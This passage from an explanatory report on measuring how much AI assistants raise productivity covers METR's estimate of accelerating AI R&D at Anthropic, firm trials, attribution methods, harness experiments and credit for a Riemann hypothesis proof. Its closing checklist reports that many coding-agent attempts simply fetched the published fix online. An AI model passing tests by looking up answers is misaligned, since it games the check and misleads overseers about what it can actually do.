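Kwa replies to the first point by looking at when the growth happened. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so he thinks wordiness can't explain much of the later growth. That seems right, but he doesn't address the worry about barely useful code, which could easily have grown as the models got better. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and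 he is less sure that it exceeds 2 than the formulas alone would suggest.

### The pace of model improvement at Anthropic

Researchers at an AI company want better models, so a rise in benchmark scores is much closer to the outcome they want than merged code is. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

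METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

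| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two readings of the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders would have found the acceleration harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

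Readers can't check much of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

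The least certain part is how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively puts it at about 80%, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. This is close to the 1.77 that Kwa's uplift implies for research as a whole, but both figures are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

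Estimating researchers' uplift from the pace of AI progress gives a much larger number. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, reasons that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive. Keeping up the pace takes still more because the easy ideas are found first, and she arrives at roughly 10.

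By the formula Kwa used, a doubling needs an uplift of only 3.5, rather than 10. The difference comes almost entirely from whether the formula separates algorithms from training compute and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is consistent with informal reports of about 12 from Anthropic's staff, but these reports are weak evidence because self-reports of uplift have been too high before.

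The choice of measure matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

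## Following the benefit into firms and the economy

Most firms judge an assistant by whether it helps them do more work, do it better or do it more cheaply. Saving time doesn't guarantee any of these, so a firm needs to track what its teams produce as well as how long they take.

| Measure | At a tax firm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Returns filed per preparer per week | Preparers may pick easier returns |
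| Defects | Returns per 100 that draw a letter from the IRS | The letters arrive months later |
| Rework | Hours spent fixing returns after the first review | Staff may not log small fixes |
| Revenue | Fees per preparer | Prices and client numbers change for other reasons |
| Staff time redeployed | Hours moved from filling in forms to advising clients | Staff may not admit to the hours they saved |

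Measures of output mean little unless defects are measured too. In the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests, but the share of their builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, according to economist Imas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Staff also have reasons to hide the time they save. One executive learned that AI was saving employees ten hours a week, which they weren't reporting because they wanted to use the time to walk their dogs, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

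Revenue and profit are closer to what a firm wants, and a few trials have measured them. Fang, Yuan and colleagues found in seven field experiments that customer service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4 assistant or a standard business guide for five months, and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well seemed to gain about 15%, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10% worse.

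### Comparing units that adopted with units that did not

A firm that compares its own figures before and after adoption can't separate the assistant's effect from everything else that changed, such as a simpler tax form. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in units that did not adopt:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Take an invented chain of tax offices. Before the third season, the managers of half the offices chose to start using an assistant.

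| Returns per preparer per week | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopted before season 3 | 17 | 20 | 26 |
| Offices that did not | 17 | 18 | 21 |

Between seasons 2 and 3, weekly returns rose by 6 at the adopting offices and by 3 at the others. The estimated effect is 3 returns a week, an increase of 13% over the 23 that the adopters would otherwise have reached. This estimate is right only if returns would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the assistant, an assumption called parallel trends.

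The first season gives a reason to doubt it. Before anyone had the assistant, the offices that later adopted it had already improved by 3 returns a week, against 1 for the rest. The keenest managers adopted first, and they had probably already been hiring well and tidying up procedures. If their offices had kept improving at the same rate, they would have reached 25 returns a week without the assistant, which means it added 1 return, or 4%. A chain without records from the first season would have credited the assistant with 3 returns.

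The error can also go the other way, since a manager who buys the assistant after a terrible season will probably see some recovery anyway. And if clients leave a slow office for one with the assistant, the comparison counts them twice, as one office's gain and the other's loss, although the chain as a whole does no more business.

The chain could avoid most of this by drawing lots to decide which offices start this year and which next year. If it is too late for that, it can look for something other than enthusiasm that decided who got the tool. When GitHub Copilot launched in 2021, it supported some programming languages and not others, and Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer compared the two groups. Saved code changes rose by 37 to 55% with the tool, mostly through debugging and small edits to other people's work.

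### Anthropic's interviews with its customers

Few firms run such comparisons, so researchers get much of what they know about AI in companies by asking them. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude and recorded nearly 300 ways these companies use AI.

| Effect of the use | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output or better quality | 55% |
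| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefit to staff | 7% |
| No confirmed business value so far | 19% |

The first three figures are probably shares of all uses, although Huxiu describes them as shares of the uses with a clear benefit. Together with the 19% of uses that had no clear benefit, a figure from AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), they add up to exactly 100%. About 5 of those 19 percentage points were uses where checking the AI's output took up the time it had saved. Only 1% of uses gave staff more rest.

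*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended work the companies already did, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Estimates of time saved would mostly miss the second half, because nobody was doing that work by hand before.

The uses that brought the most value tended to require the most reorganisation. Some firms put one person in charge of a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to the steps that models couldn't do, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. Tools that didn't change anyone's job, such as help with presentations, brought little value. At one law firm, management built automations centrally, and the people they were meant for hardly used them.

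Even if firms that reorganise gain more from AI, the reorganising may not be the cause. Firms presumably reorganise where they already expect large gains. An executive who has rebuilt a department around a model also has a reason to tell an interviewer that the change was worthwhile. A firm could test whether reorganising helps by giving the same tool to two similar departments and reorganising only one.

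Interviews can uncover things that survey writers wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as the dog walkers. They also reveal effects that a company's own before-and-after figures would miss. Two-thirds of the companies said they had hired less because of AI, while only two had laid people off after automating their jobs. A staff count would show little at most of these firms because the people affected were never hired.

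The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Every company was a current customer, so firms that had tried Claude and dropped it are missing. None had a comparison group, so one startup's claim that it would need four times as many staff without AI was a guess. The interviewers also worked for the vendor, which may have made people more polite, although the interviewees still reported plenty of failures.

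Counts of complaints need similar care. People mentioned having too much AI output to check 49 times, resistance from employees 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times, but regulation only 4 times. These counts reflect what people thought of during a conversation, not how many hours each problem takes up.

### Work inside Anthropic

Checking is also the main constraint at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers and colleagues reported that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. By August 2026, AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees.

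They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. Following the same people is better than comparing users with non-users, because each person's talent is the same before and after. The problem of the keen tax offices could still arise, though, since people may pick up a new tool just when they start a project that suits it. Anthropic's models and staff numbers also changed throughout.

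In Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. A typical session would be 40% shorter if people answered twice as fast, but only 10% shorter if agents worked twice as fast. Waiting isn't always a loss, though, since an idle agent costs little and the person may be doing something more important.

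Some of the time saved seems to have gone into managing the agents. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent on this rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from the company's growth and from hiring more non-technical staff, but meeting time rose 16% even for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

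### Costs that fall on colleagues

When one person saves time with an assistant, other people can also lose time. Huxiu describes "Claude grenades", a term Anthropic's interviewees used when heavy users sent the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or emailed the whole company with Claude. Suppose an employee saves 50 minutes by having an assistant write a long memo, and eight colleagues each need 10 extra minutes to understand it. The sender's logs would show a saving of 50 minutes, but the firm would have lost a net 30 minutes.

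Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, named this problem "workslop", meaning AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues surveyed 1,150 US employees. About 40% had received some in the past month, and they said each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. Both figures rely on employees' memories, and people may blame AI for a memo a colleague wrote badly without help. Still, a trial has to time whole teams to detect this extra work.

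A whole market can also fill with poor work. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Yet the top 1,000 releases each month in each category were better than before, and the two economists estimate that readers could end up with 25 to 50% more consumer surplus. More poor work is a smaller problem for readers, who can easily ignore bad books, than for employees, who have to read a memo from their boss.

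### Independent evidence from firms

A large independent study of AI at work found no effect on pay or hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, and linked their answers to official monthly records up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't, and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours.

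*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an abstract of the same study, found the same result for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested substantially and workers who reported large gains. So the lack of an average effect isn't due to combining serious users with people who had tried a chatbot once.

But earnings and hours don't measure output. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. On a 7.5-hour day, that group alone would have saved about 2.5% of all hours worked. If the reports are accurate, the saved time went into extra work, better work or breaks, since neither recorded hours nor pay changed. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted chatbots. The records also end before most firms had agents, so they are poor evidence about the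 tools of late 2026.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs for a 2026 study, Imas writes. Their answers about revenue implied that AI raised output per worker only slightly in 2025, by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected these effects to roughly double in 2026. When asked directly about productivity, they gave substantially higher figures. The researchers think revenue may take time to catch up, but the finance chiefs may also have overestimated the gains, as the developers in METR's study did.

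A larger survey gives a similar impression but doesn't show how big the gains are. In a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 44% said their organisations were scaling up AI and 37% reported a positive effect on earnings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains*.

In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff, most of them volunteers, three months' use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. In its evaluation, 72% of users were satisfied. In observed tasks, users made slides faster but less well than people without the tool, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made it more productive, though it had collected little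 data on this. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants across government over the same months, participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day.

### The productivity J-curve

A delay may explain some of the gap between what users report and what firms measure. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that when firms adopt a technology with many uses, measured productivity often falls before it rises, so a graph of it looks like a J. In the invented example below, a tax firm's staff spend part of their time in the first two years on training and rewriting procedures.

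| | Hours spent reorganising | Returns per hour of tax work | Returns per hour of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 15% | 100 | 85 |
| Year 2 | 10% | 115 | 104 |
| Year 3 | 0% | 130 | 130 |

The last two columns are index numbers, with the year before adoption set to 100. In year 1 the firm appears 15% less productive because the statistics count the hours spent reorganising but not the new procedures and skills those hours produced. Economists call these intangible investments. In year 3 the distortion reverses, because the firm benefits from those procedures and skills but the statistics omit them as an input. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting the intangibles tied to computers and software would put US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9% above the official level.

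The argument is plausible, and McElheran and colleagues have found signs of the same pattern with AI. It also suits vendors, because any firm with disappointing results can say it is still at the bottom of the J. A firm can guard against this by logging the hours it spends on reorganising and deciding in advance when output per hour should pass its old level. If output per hour is still below that level after the date has passed and the reorganising has finished, reorganisation is no longer a good explanation.

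### US productivity figures

The same uncertainty applies to whole economies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December 2026, estimated that US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. That is about 1.2% in the quarter itself, when output grew and hours didn't change. A month earlier, the estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The second quarter's annual rate was 2.1%. Growth over longer periods varies much less.

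| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth comes from AI. Brynjolfsson has argued that the national figures already reflect AI's contribution. Jason Furman came to agree early in 2026, after revisions raised growth over the previous year to 2.8% and put productivity 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. Imas had written that AI's gains were not yet visible in national data. He changed his mind in March, but added that the question wasn't settled.

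The figures published since then haven't strengthened the case much. Growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.4%, below the 2.8% that impressed Furman. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. Nearly three of the years since 2019 also came before ChatGPT's release. Spending on AI can also raise the figures without helping users, because a new data centre counts as output when it is built, however useful its assistants turn out to be.

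Finance chiefs put AI's contribution in 2025 at between 0.4% and 0.8%, depending on the industry. An effect of that size would be hard to see in official productivity figures. The latest revision to a single quarter raised growth over the year by 0.3 points, from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. Anthropic has projected an extra 1.8 points a year for the next decade, which would be much easier to spot if it lasted for several years.

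Comparing industries would give better evidence than the national total. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so the growth came from elsewhere, probably mostly from services. Executives saw the largest effects of AI in finance and high-skill services, so this pattern fits the idea that AI is responsible. But software and finance companies adopted AI early, as the keen managers did in the chain of tax offices, so a fair comparison would have to show that their productivity wasn't already growing faster before 2023.

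## Separating the model's share of the benefit

When a firm gets more done after installing a new assistant, several things have usually changed at once. The firm may have a better model, new software around it, staff who have learned to use both, and reorganized jobs. The question of how much of the gain came from the model has three possible meanings, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
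|---|---|
| What did having any assistant add? | People with the assistant against similar people who use whatever they would have used otherwise |
| What did this model add over another one? | Two models in the same product, with users assigned to them by chance |
| How much came from the model, and how much from the product, the users' skill or the reorganised workplace? | Every combination of the old and new versions of each |

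Answering one of these questions doesn't help much with the others. METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 answers only the second question, as does an A/B test of two models. The trial in which members of the public used chatbots to interpret medical symptoms answers the first, but it couldn't show whether a better chat window would have changed the result.

### A two-by-two experiment

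Suppose a customer support team is replacing both its model and the product built around it. The firm randomly assigns agents to the four combinations of old and new model and product, and counts the cases each group closes per hour.

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 11 |
| New model | 12 | 16 |

Changing both the model and the product raises the rate from 10 cases an hour to 16. If the firm changes the model first, the model adds 2 cases an hour and the product then adds 4. If it changes the product first, the product adds 1 and the model then adds 5. This could happen if, for instance, the new product lets the assistant look up a customer's account, which the old model does clumsily and the new one does well.

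The model's supplier can truthfully say that its model added 5 cases an hour, and the product team can truthfully say that its work added 4. These claims add up to 9 cases an hour, but the total gain was 6.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players wins together, avoids this by averaging over the possible orders:

model's share = (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5

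product's share = (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5

In the experiment, the new model alone adds 2, the new product alone adds 1, and the two together add 6, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits those 3 equally, crediting the model with 3.5 in total and the product with 2.5. The equal split follows from a rule that interchangeable contributors should get equal credit, which is a reasonable convention but not something anyone measured. If the firm was going to install the new product anyway, it has a good case for crediting the model with all 3, for a total of 5.

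For most decisions the firm doesn't need to split the benefit between the model and the product. If it already has the new product and is deciding whether to pay for the new model, the model adds 5 cases an hour. If it must keep the old product, the model adds 2. The average, 3.5, applies to neither situation, although it is a fair forecast for a supplier whose customers are divided evenly between the two products.

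The joint effect is also the hardest part to measure. With the same number of agents in each group, the margin of error on the 3 is twice that on the 3.5, so measuring the joint effect as precisely takes four times as many agents. Adding a third factor, such as a training course, doubles the number of groups to eight. A firm that can't run an experiment this large should at least change one thing at a time and record the order.

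### Swapping the software around the model

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on AI agents, where it is easy to replace either the model or the software around it, called the harness. The harness supplies the standing instructions and tools, and controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees and when the agent stops.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent). They also reran many combinations unchanged, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 hard software tasks, a rerun changed 13% of the results between pass and fail. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another.

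Some pairs of model and harness had large effects that don't show up in the average. On a larger set of 445 tasks, two of the models behaved quite differently in two of the harnesses.

| Tasks passed | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (average of two runs) | 83.6% | 81.8% |

Suppose a company switches from Qwen in OpenCode to DeepSeek in mini-SWE-agent and gains 11.7 points. If it changes the model first, the model appears to add 13.5 points and the harness to subtract 1.8. If it changes the harness first, the harness appears to add 9.2 points and the model only 2.5. In the support team the two improvements strengthened each other, but here they mostly fix the same problem. OpenCode did not resume long answers that had been cut off, which ended 34 of Qwen's attempts, and either change avoids this. Raising the limit on answer length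 also seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

A harness can matter more when the model can read only a little text at a time. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, very little for a coding agent, and compared two ways of handling the overflow. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full conversation in order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent got stuck. The same changes helped three other models.

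Other researchers split the variation in scores from such experiments into parts for the model, the harness, the interaction between them and chance. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) did this for 107 medical tasks, with five open models in five harnesses and three runs of each. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. One model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly in one harness and 77% in another. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer at all than in how good the answers were.

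That quarter seems to conflict with *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. In the paper's experiment, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. The paper also cites the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

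Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers included. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, and when models are nearly equal, other factors will explain most of the differences. Liu and Han's weakest model passed 10 to 15 of the 45 hard tasks, depending on the harness and the run, while their strongest passed 36 to 38, so the model was bound to matter more. A claim such as "the model explains three-quarters of performance" is therefore true only of the particular models and harnesses tested. A buyer choosing among the few best models is closer to Zhang and colleagues' situation. Some of the gaps Zhang and colleagues cite may still come from chance, since Liu and Han note that ten identical runs of one set-up can differ by as much as 6 points.

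The harness has a clearer effect on cost. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference small enough to be chance, but each solved task cost over three times as much in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task between harnesses whose pass rates differed by at most 8 points. The paper links the gap to turns in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. A person supervising the agent has to wait through those turns, but none of these experiments had users, so they can't show how much of that time people would lose.

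### The user's share

Schwartz and Waters argue that tests of models treat differences between users as noise to remove, although those differences may decide whether a deployment succeeds. They use the term "user entropy" for this variation in how people phrase requests, interpret the answers and act on them.

The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's economic index contains the largest published evidence on what users contribute. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded. Longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They also brought different work, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the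 type of use and the country.

Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better with practice. People who had used it longer went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a task outright, which fits that explanation. But people who got little out of Claude may have left before they reached six months, and the controls can't correct for this because the comparison includes only people who stayed.

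A gap of this size could appear without anyone learning if less successful users quit more often. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, an average of 70%, and nobody improves. If 70% of the more successful half and 30% of the less successful half are still using Claude after six months, the remaining users average 74%. That is 4 points higher, the same as Anthropic's figure.

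Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who left. It could test whether quitting explains the gap by checking how the people who stayed did in their first week. If they were already succeeding 74% of the time, quitting explains the whole gap. If they started at 70%, they got better. Models also improved over those months, so the comparison would need newcomers from the same weeks. A cleaner test would be to give a random half of new users a lesson in using Claude.

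The judge may also introduce error, because experienced users may write clearer requests and say when something has worked, which would make their conversations look more successful to a model reading the transcript. Even if accurate, 3 to 5 points is modest next to the 17-point gap between software development and managing personal life in the index's January edition.

The finding is consistent with the trials in which novices gained most from AI, because those trials measured experience in the job, not experience with Claude. A new support agent may have used Claude for a year.

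### Whether people and models do better together

A person and a model together often do no better than the better of the two would alone, even though they should if the user adds skill. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination beat people working alone but did worse, on average, than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on creating content. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

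Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used older systems that made a single prediction, so the average is a poor guide to current assistants. But in the medical trial, people using chatbots also did much worse than the chatbots alone.

The arithmetic of reviewing a model's work explains why this happens. Let m be the share of the model's answers that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then

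accuracy together = m + (1 − m)·c − m·o

The reviewer improves on the model's accuracy only if she catches more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − m)·c must be larger than m·o. Suppose a tax preparer wrongly overrules 2% of an assistant's correct entries. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, she has to catch more than 8% of its errors to improve accuracy. At 90% she has to catch more than 18%, and at 97% about 65%. So a reviewer who improved the results of last year's model can make the results of a more accurate model worse, even if she reviews just as well as before. She may still be worth keeping if the errors she catches would cost more than the ones she introduces.

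A firm should therefore include a group in which the model works alone, wherever that is safe. Otherwise, the firm can find that preparers do better with the assistant and miss that the assistant would have done even better alone.

### Credit for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

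*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement about what he and Claude each did. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he steered them to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is the best account available, but Alpöge is one of the two contributors and works for the company that makes Claude.

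The three attribution questions have different answers here. Whether people would have found a proof without AI depends partly on a draft proof of over 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, and by his own account it is far from ready. If it is sound, then Alpöge and Claude added an earlier proof and some different ideas.

It is harder to tell how much depended on the particular model. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. By November, Claude may have improved, Alpöge was steering it, and OpenAI had announced a related result on 6 October, the date Alpöge's timeline begins. Nobody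 can say which of these changes mattered most.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He credits guidance from Alpöge, the mathematician, along with Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which many people built over years. All of these went into the proof, but that doesn't show that all were necessary, since nobody has reported giving the same model the same starting ideas without Alpöge. A fair test would now need a model with no access to the published proof.

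The Shapley value doesn't help either. If neither Alpöge nor Claude could have succeeded without the other, each gets half, regardless of how they divided the thinking. If the library was also indispensable, each of the three gets a third, and adding OpenAI's October result makes it a quarter. The shares depend entirely on how many contributors someone chose to list. A firm has the same problem when it tries to divide the whole benefit of an assistant between the model and the chat window, since neither does anything alone. The split is informative only if it is based on a comparison with another model or another window.

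Credit also depends on what one thinks the achievement was. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that this one hasn't. On that view, most of the valuable work is still to come. Rubinstein (2026) has begun some of it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November the guide had reduced the proof to thirteen statements in more familiar mathematics, none of which it fully proved. If mathematicians come to understand the proof this way, credit for that understanding will be shared among more people, and more companies' models, than credit for the proof itself.

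### Checking a claim that a model saved time

Someone who reads that "the model saved 30%" should ask for the following before crediting the model.

- What the comparison was: no AI, an older model, or whatever people normally used. If the comparison group could use other AI tools, the reader needs to know how many did.
- The exact model version and its settings, such as how much reasoning it was allowed.
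- The product around it, including its tools and web access. In some of Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models simply fetched the published fix from the internet, and the researchers discarded those runs.
- Anything else that changed in the same period, such as training, staffing or the way the work was divided.
- Who the users were, how long they had used the assistant, and who refused, quit or held tasks back. Missing people and tasks distorted even METR's randomised trials.
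- Whether the 30% is a time saving or a gain in speed, and whether the time includes checking, corrections and colleagues' hours.
- Whether the quality of the work stayed the same, according to someone who didn't know which work used AI.
- The margin of error, and for automated tests, how much the score moves when the same set-up runs again.
- Who paid for the study and who could see the data.

A tax software company that met these demands would have to write something like: "From February to April, we randomly assigned 400 preparers at 20 firms to model A or model B in the same version of our software. All had used the software for at least six months, and nine dropped out. Those with B took 8% less time per return, including checking and corrections (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%), and outside reviewers found no more errors in their returns." This is much less impressive than 30%, and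 it doesn't show how either model compares with using no AI, but a reader could credit the 8% to the model.
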